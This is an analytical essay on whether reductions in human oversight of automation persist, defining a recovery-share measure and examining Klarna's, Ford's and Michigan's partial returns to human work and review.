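# Reversals of AI automation as evidence on whether declines in human oversight are sticky

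## The question and how to measure a return to human oversight

A reversal of AI automation occurs when human workers or human review return to a task from which AI or other automation had removed them. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that some employers had rehired laid-off workers after AI tools performed worse than expected. This rehiring has been nicknamed the "AI boomerang", though nobody knows how common it is. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that began recruiting customer service staff again in 2025. In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short.

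These cases seem to conflict with a prediction from AI governance, the field that studies how institutions can keep AI under control. The prediction is that human oversight, meaning people's practical ability to check, correct or stop what an automated system does, stays low once competition has reduced it. That looks too pessimistic if a company can regret an automation decision and undo it within a couple of years. But most of the publicised cases don't test the prediction directly, because they concern people who came back to do the work rather than to check an automated system's work.

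### The prediction, step by step

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) described strong pressures to replace humans with AI and reduce oversight, and compared them to natural selection. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) took the argument further and warned that the resulting loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible". Applied to a single industry, the argument has three steps.

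1. Each firm chooses how much checking to pay for.
2. A rival cuts its checking and can now deliver faster or more cheaply. The first firm's checks cost what they always did, but they also lose it business, so in relative terms they have become dearer. It cuts too.
3. The lower level becomes the starting point for the next period. The reviewers have left, and managers have set prices and deadlines on the assumption that nobody will stop to look.

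In the second step, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind companies that hand control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that checking can become more expensive relative to automation even if rivals do nothing, because computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task while slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the cost of verifying the result.

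Those two steps explain a fall, but only the third explains why it should last. Formal work on AI races has often left out this third step. Armstrong and colleagues (2016), cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the 2016 model is static. Developers choose once how much safety to give up for speed, so the model cannot show whether safety later recovers.

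The case for the third step comes mostly from informal argument. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an economy so dependent on AI that removing it would be ruinously expensive, and where people have lost the skills they would need to take charge again. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related effect that can begin before a task is automated, when firms and workers who expect the automation stop investing in the human ability to do the task.

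A fall in checking is not necessarily a mistake. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model in which each owner chooses an intensity of verification, at a cost that rises with the square of that intensity. Owners do not necessarily choose too little, because when every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, which reduces the return each owner expected. Without a risk that all firms share, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. A shared risk adds a reason to verify more, because each firm's checks then also make losses less likely for the others. So a low level of oversight does not by itself show that competition has gone wrong, and a return to more oversight may be an ordinary correction.

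### Three ways oversight could respond

A decline in oversight is sticky if it persists after the conditions that caused it have gone. Oversight could respond to changing conditions in three ways. It may follow them, falling when checking stops being worthwhile and rising when it becomes worthwhile again. It may show hysteresis, where restoring oversight takes a larger change in conditions than removing it did. Or it may ratchet, so that it can fall but does not rise again.

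A made-up example shows how the three are related. Suppose a bank pays €100,000 a year for a team that reviews automated loan decisions. The bank keeps the team as long as it prevents more than €100,000 a year in expected losses. If the bank disbands the team, rebuilding it would cost €150,000 in recruitment and training. Spread over three years, that adds €50,000 a year, so the team would have to prevent more than €150,000 a year in expected losses to be worth bringing back. When the bank's estimate of preventable losses is between the two thresholds, it would keep an existing team but not rebuild a disbanded one. For example, a failure that raises the estimate from €80,000 to €120,000 a year would not bring the team back.

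This gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis. If rebuilding the team were free, the thresholds would coincide and oversight would rise and fall with conditions. The bank could not restore the team at any price if nobody were left who could judge a loan, and the decline in oversight would then be a ratchet, meaning it could not be reversed.

Economists know the pattern from markets that firms enter and leave. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows for a broad class of cases that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs (money a firm cannot get back) increase. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. In it, a manager switches between a reliable but expensive human-assisted mode and an autonomous one, and pays a fee for each switch, which discourages repeated handovers. Firms could allow for this before they automate. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias,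 Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a scoring method that includes the cost of reintroducing human oversight.

There is also a formal version of the ratchet, in *The enrichment paradox* (2026). Human capability H and the share of tasks delegated to AI, D, both run from 0 to 1, and capability changes over time as

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term is learning, which happens only on the tasks people still do. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. When H is close to zero, people have almost no skill left to build on, so learning nearly stops. The paper concludes that even removing the AI completely cannot restore the lost capability, and compares this to the irreversible loss of genes in some organisms.

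The equation seems to support something weaker. If D is zero, so that people do everything again, and the small constant ε is ignored, the remaining term is αH(1 − H), which is positive for any H between 0 and 1. Recovery is slow at first, but the paper's own stability analysis has capability growing "from any positive seed". Climbing back to H = 0.5 takes about 1.4/α units of time from 0.2 and about 4.6/α, more than three times as long, from 0.01. The equation produces a strict ratchet only if the skill vanishes entirely and ε is zero.

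The three possibilities differ most clearly in what should happen after an automated system fails.

| | After a minor failure | After a severe failure or outside compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight follows conditions | Some checks return | Checks return to whatever level the new estimate of risk justifies |
| Hysteresis | Nothing changes | Checks return, but late and often only in part |
| Ratchet | Nothing changes | The organisation pays compensation or repairs the software, and the checks stay off |

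One genuine return of oversight therefore rules out a strict ratchet for that task. It does not distinguish between the other two possibilities, which requires knowing how strong the pressure to restore the checks was compared with the pressure that removed them. The absence of a return is even harder to interpret. The AI may have improved, so that the old checks would now catch little, or rivals may still be running without checks, so that the original pressure never went away. In either case, the decline is not sticky in the sense defined above, however long it lasts.

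### Doing the work and checking it

In a staff reversal, people go back to doing the work, as when Klarna recruited people to answer customers. In a review reversal, people go back to checking or approving what the automated system does.

The closest example of a review reversal in these sources is from Michigan. In 2013 the state began using MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, to label claimants as fraudsters with no human involvement, and it falsely accused roughly 40,000 people. Litigation and new legislation eventually forced a change. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, reconstructs this case and five other welfare systems and finds an "institutional ratchet", in which systems routinely drift towards control of claimants but move back only under outside intervention of disproportionate force. Since moving back is possible,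 this is hysteresis in the terms used here. The evidence about oversight is somewhat indirect, because the drift in the six cases was mainly in the systems' purpose, the claimants' rights of appeal and the legal basis, while the position of human oversight mostly stayed the same. Dedyaev gives the length and cost of the Michigan reversal but no figure for how much human review was restored.

News coverage can easily blur the two kinds of return. Bussewitz reports that hiring managers told the staffing firm Robert Half they had refilled jobs cut in AI-linked layoffs because the roles needed "human oversight" and skills such as relationship management. The phrase could mean supervising a machine or just doing a job carefully. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jobs where the person mostly validates the AI's output from jobs where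 the person still leads the work. But its category for cases like Klarna, "quality-driven reversion", describes why the automation was rolled back and would cover either kind of return.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where people and AI get the work done, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and can intervene in it. Oversight on this definition is deliberate, so an organisation has to assign someone to it. A call-centre agent who sorts out a missing refund but sees none of the company chatbot's conversations belongs to the task layer. Hiring a hundred more such agents would shorten the queue without increasing supervision of the chatbot.

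The same agent can sometimes act as a check on the chatbot. When the chatbot escalates a conversation it cannot finish, the agent can correct its mistakes. When a customer complains about the chatbot's answer, the complaint helps oversight if the agent can pass it to someone able to change the system. The agent may also have the authority to override the chatbot, for instance by granting a refund the chatbot refused.

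In a large experiment in August 2024, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*) studied 647 customer service workers on Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. A control group of 345 workers answered every chat themselves. The other 302 both supervised an AI system that handled standardised enquiries and answered the remaining chats themselves. They could watch the AI's chats and take over when they saw fit, and software also flagged and escalated chats that seemed to be going wrong.

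Human takeovers worked well when the AI couldn't solve a technical problem, but less well when the software escalated a chat because the customer was already frustrated. In those chats, workers sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Supervisors who stepped in earlier, on their own judgment, were better able to limit the damage. Escalation therefore counts as oversight, but it may be a weak form of oversight when it happens late.

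The experiment also shows why headcount is a misleading measure of oversight. The AI handled only standardised chats, which made up less than 10 percent of the total. If people divided their attention in proportion to chat volume, counting each of the 302 people as a full-time overseer would overstate the supervision more than tenfold. A better measure is the time spent checking, expressed in full-time equivalents (one equals the work of one full-time employee).

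### The recovery share

The recovery share, R, is the part of the lost human work or review that an organisation later restores:

R = (level after return − lowest level) / (original level − lowest level)

R runs from 0 (none of the loss restored) to 1 (all of it restored). Suppose a company cuts 100 reviewers to 20 and later raises the number to 50. It lost 80 and restored 30, so R is 30/80, or 0.375. The company could truthfully say that its review team was back to half its old size, even though it had restored well under half of the reviewers it lost.

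R doesn't measure how deep the cut was. A firm that goes from 100 reviewers to 90 and back to 95 scores 0.5, which is higher than the first company's score, although it cut only a tenth of its reviewers. R should therefore be reported with the original and lowest levels.

Workload matters even more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight, the demand for it, and the oversight people actually achieve, and AI tends to increase the demand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly points out that a team's capacity to review code does not grow because its AI agents write more of it. Suppose the 100 reviewers originally covered 1,000 automated decisions a day, and the system was making 4,000 a day by the time of the cut. The number of reviewers per daily decision fell from 0.1 to 0.005 and then rose to 0.0125, so R is now about 0.08.

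Even a workload-adjusted R leaves out time, cause and durability, which need recording separately for each case.

The measured time to return depends on which event counts as the return. Dedyaev dates Michigan's automated fraud findings to 2013–2015 and the legal reversal to 2017–2024, and puts the length of the reversal at nine years. The last event in that sequence is a $20 million settlement for the people harmed. A measure of oversight should instead use the date when a person again had to make the decision, which can be long before anyone receives compensation.

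The best available indicator of how much pressure a return to human oversight required is who forced it. Managers restoring checks because their own figures look bad suggests a fairly low threshold, while a court order suggests a high one. Dedyaev decided in advance that a reversal through ordinary management, at a cost comparable to that of the original change, would count against the ratchet. None of the six welfare systems provided an example. This is not conclusive because, as Dedyaev acknowledges, records are fuller where there was a conflict, and a manager who quietly reinstates a check leaves little record of it.

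People can easily overlook whether a return to human oversight lasted, because announcements tend to get more attention than what follows them. If a company restores human review after a scandal and drops it again two years later, R was high for two years and then the decline resumed.

Finally, headcount can recover without reviewers regaining the authority to overrule the system. If all 100 reviewers returned but could only comment on the system's decisions, not block them, R measured by headcount would be 1 even though hardly any oversight had returned. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions that an overseer has to meet: the power to affect the outcome, knowledge of what to do and when, enough self-control to do it, and the intention to reduce the risk. Hiring people doesn't guarantee any of these, and the job itself may weaken some of them. *AI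 Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising today's AI agents degrades the abilities that supervision requires.

Dedyaev judges whether oversight is real by how often reviewers reject the system's recommendation. This is a sensible start, but a low rejection rate can mean either a good system or a reviewer who approves everything. Checking a sample of approved decisions would help tell the two apart.

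## How much human work came back at Klarna

Klarna recruited customer service agents again in 2025, but its published figures don't show that people took work back from its AI assistant. Klarna estimates that the assistant was doing about 22 percent more work in November 2025 than at its launch in early 2024. The company hasn't published how many human agents it added, so outsiders can't calculate its recovery share, the part of the lost human work that returned.

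### From the launch to the change of course

Klarna lets shoppers buy now and pay later. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2023. Hogg reported in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (2024) that the company also stopped recruiting in 2023 for every role except engineering. The hiring freeze therefore came before the AI assistant, which began answering customers in early 2024.

In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said that customers got their problems solved in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before, made 25 percent fewer repeat enquiries, and rated the assistant as highly as human agents. OpenAI lists the same results on its website, but this isn't independent confirmation, since OpenAI supplies the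 technology. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 at the end of 2023 and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public (Banking Dive, 2025). The workforce fell by 21 percent in each year, and the assistant can't have caused the first fall because Klarna hadn't launched it yet. A Klarna spokesperson told Hogg in early 2024 that AI did not directly explain the previous year's decline. A year later, Klarna gave AI a larger role in the 2023 cuts when it told investors in the prospectus that the reduction came from a strategic decision to cut headcount and use AI to run more efficiently.

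Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's co-founder and chief executive, expected to go much further. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported him saying that the company talked internally about having roughly 2,000 employees, with no fixed deadline. In February 2025, he said AI could already do every job people do.

Siemiatkowski changed his tone in May 2025. He told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that the result was lower quality (summarised in Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna was also trying out what he called an "Uber type of setup", in which agents work remotely and choose their own hours. The scheme had two agents at the time, and pay started at 400 Swedish kronor (about $41), presumably per hour.

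In September 2025, as Klarna was about to list on the New York Stock Exchange, Siemiatkowski went a little further. "We probably over indexed a little bit on that," he said in Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), adding that the company had spent six months trying to correct its course. He was talking about Klarna's use of AI to cut costs generally, which included marketing and business software as well as customer service. Reuters counted more than two dozen vacancies on the company's jobs page but did not report how many were in customer service.

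Some of the new customer service staff came from inside Klarna. Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*, relayed a Business Insider story based on three employees' accounts. Klarna had told people in marketing, engineering, legal and other teams that their roles were no longer a priority, placed them in a reassignment pool, and moved many to customer support. Business Insider could not establish how many. These moves added customer service staff, but Klarna may have made them to find work for people whose old jobs it had cut, whether or not the AI assistant was falling short.

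By Siemiatkowski's account, Klarna changed course because managers looked at the service and decided they had cut spending on it too far. He did not attribute the change to a court, a regulator or any single failure. If that is right, it took little outside pressure to start the reversal. But he was also speaking to potential investors, and he told Reuters that investors would care more about growth and what Klarna offered its customers than about small savings.

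Klarna did not support its admission with measurements, so the size of the drop in quality is hard to judge. The good satisfaction scores from the launch don't rule out a real problem. In GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025), Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not deal with complicated questions. The assistant could still do well on simple questions, which make up much of the volume. If it gets the easy chats and human agents get the hard ones, equal satisfaction scores may mean that the assistant is worse, because the human agents earned the same score on harder cases.

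### What did not reverse

Even in May 2025, Klarna did not present the change as a retreat from AI. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing employees who left, although it was hiring freelance customer service agents. Another spokesperson, Clare Nordstrom, told the trade publication CX Dive that the assistant was still handling two-thirds of customer enquiries.

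The two-thirds figure may not have been a new measurement. Nordstrom also cited a 25 percent drop in repeat issues, the same number as in the launch announcement, and an 82 percent improvement in response times, which matches the earlier reduction from 11 minutes to two. She may have been repeating results from the assistant's first month, which would be little evidence of how Klarna divided the work 15 months later.

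In November 2025, six months after the promise of more human service, Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved the company $60 million. CX Dive (2025) gives the figure at the beginning of that year as 700, but Klarna had first announced 700 in February 2024, so the increase of about 22 percent could have taken anywhere from ten months to nearly two years. The assistant was doing more work after the supposed reversal than when Klarna introduced it.

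Klarna's active users also increased by about 23 percent, from 93 million at the end of 2024 to more than 114 million by the third quarter of 2025 (Klarna, 2025), so the assistant's workload grew almost exactly as fast as the customer base. If customers asked for help about as often as before, the assistant's share of the work stayed roughly the same, and the work left for human agents also grew by about 23 percent. Klarna would then have needed more agents even without moving any type of enquiry from the assistant back to people.

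Klarna's total employment kept falling. Klarna (2026) reported in February that it had 49 percent fewer employees than in the last quarter of 2022, which implies a headcount of about 2,800. Morningstar's *Klarna Group PLC* profile lists 2,831. Klarna therefore lost about 600 employees, or 17 percent of its staff, in 2025, the year newspapers described it as hiring people again.

*Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a podcast in which Siemiatkowski said that Klarna was recruiting its most enthusiastic customers to work part-time as agents. He described a future service with two tiers, in which AI handles basic support and people provide a "VIP" experience, though he also said that everyone who wants a human connection should get one. He said that customer satisfaction with the new agents was "through the roof" but gave no number. On the same podcast,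 he predicted that Klarna would keep shrinking, to fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030.

A few days later, *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue* (Mukherjee, 2026) reported that he expected a growing share of Klarna's staff to support customers. Because the workforce is shrinking, a larger share may not mean more people. For example, if 20 percent of 3,000 employees support customers today and 30 percent of 2,000 do in 2030, the number is 600 in both cases.

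Klarna has also kept giving AI new tasks. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a November press release, announced a personal assistant that can find and buy products for customers through WhatsApp or iMessage. The assistant opened with a waiting list.

### What the figures can and can't show

The figure of 700 agents is Klarna's estimate of how many people it would have needed to handle the assistant's chats; the company did not dismiss 700 agents when the assistant went live. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents supply 112,000 hours, or just under three minutes for each of the assistant's 2.3 million conversations. Customers had previously waited 11 minutes for a solution. Both figures can be right if agents handled several chats at once, or if many of the assistant's conversations were so short or simple that they would have taken a person hardly any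 time. Klarna's announcement did not explain how it calculated the estimate, so the rise to 853 could partly reflect a change in method.

Employee headcount is an even poorer guide to the customer service workforce, because Klarna outsourced most of that work. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski spoke of replacing thousands of outsourced workers with the new remote agents. Outsourced agents were never among Klarna's 5,527 employees, so the decline in headcount doesn't include any who lost work to the assistant. It does include engineers and marketers who had nothing to do with customer chats. Outsourcing also helps explain why accounts of the cuts conflict. News stories often state that Klarna laid off workers to make room for the assistant, whereas Siemiatkowski said on the podcast that nobody at Klarna had lost their job and that the company had reduced outsourcing and left vacancies unfilled. His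 statement could be true even if agents at outside contractors lost their jobs.

The only figure for the size of the whole agent pool comes from a weak source. Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees*, a short summary of news from 2024, says Klarna expected to go from 3,000 customer service staff to 2,300. That fits both the 700 in Klarna's announcement and the "thousands" of outsourced workers a year later. If the figure is roughly right, most of the agents never left, and the assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but took on less than a quarter of the human work, as one would expect if it mostly handled the easy questions.

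Klarna's stated aim for the "Uber-type" pilot was for the new agents to replace outsourced ones. When a student in Sweden takes over chats from a contractor's call centre, the service may improve, but the amount of human work stays the same. Klarna could therefore recruit a thousand such agents without reversing any automation.

Klarna's accounts offer further evidence because they report the cost of customer service and operations. Using annual figures from the prospectus, Fintech Takes (2025) found that these costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and by only $37 million in 2024, the year it launched. The 2024 fall is close to the $40 million benefit Klarna had predicted from the assistant, but given the larger fall the year before, much of that saving might have happened without the assistant.

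The half-year amounts below come from Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026).

| Period | Customer service and operations | Total revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | (not shown) | about 15% |
| 2023 | $240 million | $2.3 billion | about 10% |
| 2024 | $203 million | $2.8 billion | about 7% |
| First half of 2025 | $102 million | $1.52 billion | 6.7% |
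| First half of 2026 | $112 million | $2.05 billion | 5.5% |

Klarna's spending on customer service rose about 10 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, after the company changed course. Revenue rose 35 percent over the same period, or about 27 percent excluding gains from selling customer loans, so customer service spending fell relative to revenue.

Klarna's customer service and operations costs do not clearly show a turnaround in May 2025. Its *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) show costs of $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, up 20 percent from $44 million a year earlier, but the earlier quarter was unusually low. Costs were about $55 million in the last quarter of 2024 (the full year minus the first nine months), when Siemiatkowski was still praising the savings from AI, and $51 million in each of the next two quarters.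 The $53 million falls within the range of those three quarters, so the 20 percent rise is weak evidence of a substantial return of human agents. A clearer increase came in the second quarter of 2026, when costs reached $58 million.

That increase is in costs, not headcount, and the line covers "operations" as well as customer service. Exchange rates may also have contributed, because Klarna reports in dollars but employs most of its staff in Sweden and Germany. Klarna can claim the $60 million saving even though costs rose, by comparing them with what it would have paid people to serve a larger customer base.

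The accounts allow a rough estimate of how many agents Klarna could have added. An extra $10 million in half a year is $20 million a year. By Klarna's launch figures, replacing 700 agents was worth $40 million, or about $57,000 each. At that rate, the whole increase would pay for about 350 full-time agents, half the number that the assistant supposedly replaced. This estimate is generous because it assumes that none of the money went on higher wages, software or anything else. The number could still be higher, because freelancers may cost less than $57,000 a year and Klarna may have cut other expenses within the same line.

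Adding 350 agents to a pool of 2,300 would increase it by about 15 percent. Klarna's active customers grew by 28 percent in 2025 alone. So even on this generous estimate, Klarna would have fewer human agents per customer than before the reversal.

The chat figures also suggest that little human work came back. Assuming that people handled every chat before the launch, their share fell to one-third afterward, and it was still one-third in May 2025 if Nordstrom's figure was up to date. The recovery share for chats, which already allows for the growing workload, was therefore about zero at the time of the announcement. It probably stayed near zero until November, because the assistant's workload and the customer base grew at the same rate. No recovery share can be calculated for the number of agents. The two agents in the first pilot show that the reversal was real, but they did not add to the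 total amount of human work if they replaced outsourced agents.

Service may still have improved for customers. Klarna may have shortened the wait for a person, or given difficult cases to agents who know the product better. It could have done both without taking any chats away from the assistant.

### Whether any oversight came back

The part of the reversal closest to human oversight is the promise that customers can always reach a person, but this option seems to have existed from the start. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to human support. He called it "basically" a filter in front of customer support. In 2025 Klarna made this option more prominent and perhaps gave it better staff, but it doesn't seem to have restored something it had removed.

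Letting customers ask for a person is also a limited safeguard, because it depends on the customer noticing a problem. For example, the assistant might wrongly tell a customer that the deadline for returning a coat has passed. If the customer doubts the answer, they can ask for a person, who may correct it. If they believe it, they keep the coat and nobody at Klarna learns of the mistake, so hiring more agents would help only in the first case.

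The new agents might help to improve the assistant indirectly. Nordstrom described the pilot role as combining customer service with "real-time product feedback". That would include some oversight if the feedback covered the assistant's errors, but she did not say it covered the assistant. She also did not describe agents as reading the assistant's conversations and stepping in, as the workers in the Taobao experiment could. Klarna has publicly described its agents as answering the customers who reach them.

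A more promising candidate is a weekly routine, unrelated to the recruitment drive, that Klarna (2025) described on a call with investors in November 2025. Each week, staff interview more than 200 customers and inspect 5,000 interactions in detail. They identify about 75 possible improvements, and the company makes about 20. Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had focused on this even more over the past year, so it may have grown while the company was returning to human service.

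Siemiatkowski presented the routine as a way to find faults in Klarna's products and did not say whether the 5,000 interactions include chats with the assistant. If they were all chats with the assistant, staff would be looking at less than 1 percent of its conversations, based on its first-month volume of about 530,000 a week. A random sample of that size would still help find common faults. For example, an error that affects one chat in a thousand would turn up about five times a week. But the sample would rarely catch a particular mistake in time to help the customer. If few of the 5,000 interactions involve the assistant, the routine is mostly market research.

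Klarna's reversal also can't show whether a company that stops checking its AI will start again. Klarna cut the human work of answering customers and then brought some of it back, an unknown and probably modest amount. It had no AI assistant to supervise before 2024, and it did not announce that it had employed reviewers to check the assistant's answers and then cut them.

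## What prompted Ford, Commonwealth Bank and Michigan to restore people

An automated system can go wrong for years without anyone bringing people back to do or check its work. Someone has to notice the fault, connect it to the absence of people, and have both the power and a reason to act. Klarna's managers seem to have done all of this themselves after deciding that service quality had dropped. Ford's managers also acted on their own, but only after several years of expensive defects. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, staff spotted the mistake and their union got the bank to undo it within weeks. In Michigan, people falsely accused of benefit fraud knew that the state was wrong, but the state brought back human decisions only after a lawsuit and pressure from federal officials.

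### From a fault to a decision

If a call centre cuts too many agents, the queue gets longer and everyone who works there soon knows. Errors that a reviewer used to catch are much harder to see once the reviewer has gone, because the reviewer was the person who would have noticed them. Managers then depend on some other signal, such as a complaint, an appeal or a repair bill, which may arrive long after the error.

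Managers then need to work out what caused the fault. Suppose a factory replaces its inspectors with cameras and warranty claims go up two years later. The cameras might be to blame, but so might a new supplier, a rushed design or inexperienced engineers. Even if managers correctly blame the cameras, they may decide that buying better ones is cheaper than bringing back inspectors.

The people who understand the problem often can't fix it. For example, a call-centre agent can't reinstate a colleague, and a director who can may have promised shareholders the savings or may run an organisation that loses little when it treats people badly.

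The chances of passing each of these steps multiply. Suppose that in a given year there is an 80 percent chance that someone notices a fault, a 50 percent chance that they then trace it to missing staff, and a 50 percent chance that someone with authority then acts. The chance that people are restored that year is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 percent, so restoring them would take five years on average. Perfect detection would raise the yearly chance only to 25 percent, and it would make no difference if nobody with authority had a reason to act.

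### Ford's slow return to experienced engineers

Ford took on 350 veteran engineers, nicknamed "gray beards", over three years. Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters on a June 2026 call that Ford had mistakenly expected that introducing AI and feeding in its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*.

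Some news outlets recast this as layoffs. Ziegler (2026), in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*, reported that Ford had laid off the engineers to replace them with AI. Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, wrote that Ford had fired many of its engineers in favour of AI.

Ford's own account is different. According to Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans*, Poon told The Verge, a technology news site, that many experienced employees had left before anyone could pass their knowledge on to the AI systems. He doesn't seem to have said that Ford dismissed them to make room for AI, and Stan (2026), in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, found him vague about why they had left.

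A 2019 restructuring may explain some of the departures. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the shortage of expertise to that year, when Ford cut about 7,000 white-collar jobs under then chief executive Jim Hackett. Ford said the cuts would make it more agile and flatten its management structure. The Autopian's *Why Ford Needed ‘Graybeards’ To Fix Problems AI Couldn’t Even See* also points to 2019 and quotes an email in which Hackett complained that Ford's operating margin of 4.4 percent was about half what it should be. This sounds like ordinary cost-cutting, but neither article shows how many of the 7,000 jobs belonged to the kind of expert Ford later sought.

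Not all 350 engineers "came back". TTNews reports that many were former employees and others came from suppliers. In other accounts, including Bussewitz's, the 350 include people Ford promoted, who had therefore never left. Ford's own article about its quality gains mentions only "roughly 300" hires (Ford, 2026). The other 50 or so may be promotions, though Ford does not explain the difference. Outsiders can't calculate what share of the departed experts Ford replaced, because they don't know how many left or how many of the 350 were replacements. Dividing 350 by 7,000 gives 5 percent, but this compares specialist engineers with white-collar jobs of every kind.

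Ford probably lost experts for reasons that had little to do with AI, relied on automated quality systems in their absence, and then found that those systems had too little expert knowledge to work with. Ford therefore only partly fits the definition of a reversal, because automation seems to have taken over some of the experts' work without causing them to leave.

Ford could easily see that something was wrong. In 2023 its redesigned Super Duty pickup had hundreds of quality defects, and Ford had to slow production and hold back finished trucks for inspection by hand. Carscoops puts the loss at $1 billion. By mid-2024 recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year (Rogelberg 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*).

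Ford also had a strong reason to act, because a carmaker pays for recalls and warranty repairs itself. If a veteran engineer costs $200,000 a year (an assumed figure), 350 of them cost $70 million. Reducing the recall bill by about 1.5 percent would cover that.

Working out the cause probably took longer. A weak design can take years to reach customers and lead to a recall. The Autopian notes that many of the problem vehicles seem to date from the late 2010s to the early 2020s, and a lot else changed at Ford in that period. Ford's account mentions the pandemic, remote work and the growing complexity of software in cars. Poon said the company recognized "several years ago" that it was neither solving problems effectively nor preventing them. If the trouble began with the cuts of 2019, Ford took about four years to start hiring experts in 2023, although it did so "pretty quickly" according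 to Bradley's headline.

The engineers returned partly to make the automation better. They retrained the AI tools and improved how those tools collect data. They also mentor younger colleagues and run mandatory weekly design reviews, where they act as what Ford calls "internal auditors", looking for weak points before a design reaches the factory. During testing, a team working with one specialist, Samuel Matt, found a fault in the manual tailgate closure for a new option on the Explorer.

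Ford still relies heavily on automated checks. It has more than 1,000 AI cameras in 33 plants that check features such as hose and electrical connections and alert an operator to faults, so the operator can correct them before the part moves down the line. It also uses more than 100,000 AI-powered tests to find software bugs.

Ford's case mixes the two kinds of reversal. The design reviews are a staff reversal, because people are again doing quality work that Ford had expected automated systems to handle. Retraining the AI tools is closer to human oversight, because the engineers are correcting how an automated system behaves, although they don't have to approve each of its decisions. It's less clear how much power the specialists have in the design reviews. Ford calls the reviews mandatory, but attendance can be mandatory even if the specialists can't block a design.

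### How much the engineers explain

Ford's quality did improve. In its study of new cars, JD Power (2026) ranked Ford first among mass-market brands, up from tenth the year before, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles. Ford says this is 41 fewer than in 2025, which implies a score of about 193 then. The industry average also fell, from 192 to 175, so the average carmaker improved by 17 points without Ford's engineers. Ford improved by 24 points more than the average, which is still a large difference.

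A good part of Ford's lead over the industry average came from infotainment (screens, audio and phone connections), where the veterans may have mattered less. Ford made its biggest gain there and says it did 11 points better than the average. Over the whole study, it beat the average by 23 points. If both figures count problems per 100 vehicles, infotainment accounts for nearly half of the lead. Ford attributes the infotainment gain to better software, and it overhauled its software checks with automated tests and a quality team of 40. The veterans' design reviews are part of vehicle engineering. Some of the veterans may have helped with software too, but the infotainment gain looks at least as much like a success for automated testing as for the veterans.

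Ford changed many other things at the same time. It replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, and in 2023 it brought those departments together with its quality teams under Galhotra. It involved suppliers earlier in development, which it credits with a 30 percent reduction in problems at launch, and it now tests vehicles to the equivalent of 15 years or 225,000 miles of use. Galhotra said the veteran engineers were "at the heart" of the turnaround, but the published figures don't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

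Ford's savings are similarly hard to attribute. Its warranty costs in the third quarter of 2025 were about $450 million lower than a year earlier, and National CIO Review's *Ford's Operational Edge* credits AI defect detection as well as stricter engineering reviews and long-term quality tracking. In June 2026, Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, spoke of "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" in savings from lower warranty and recall costs.

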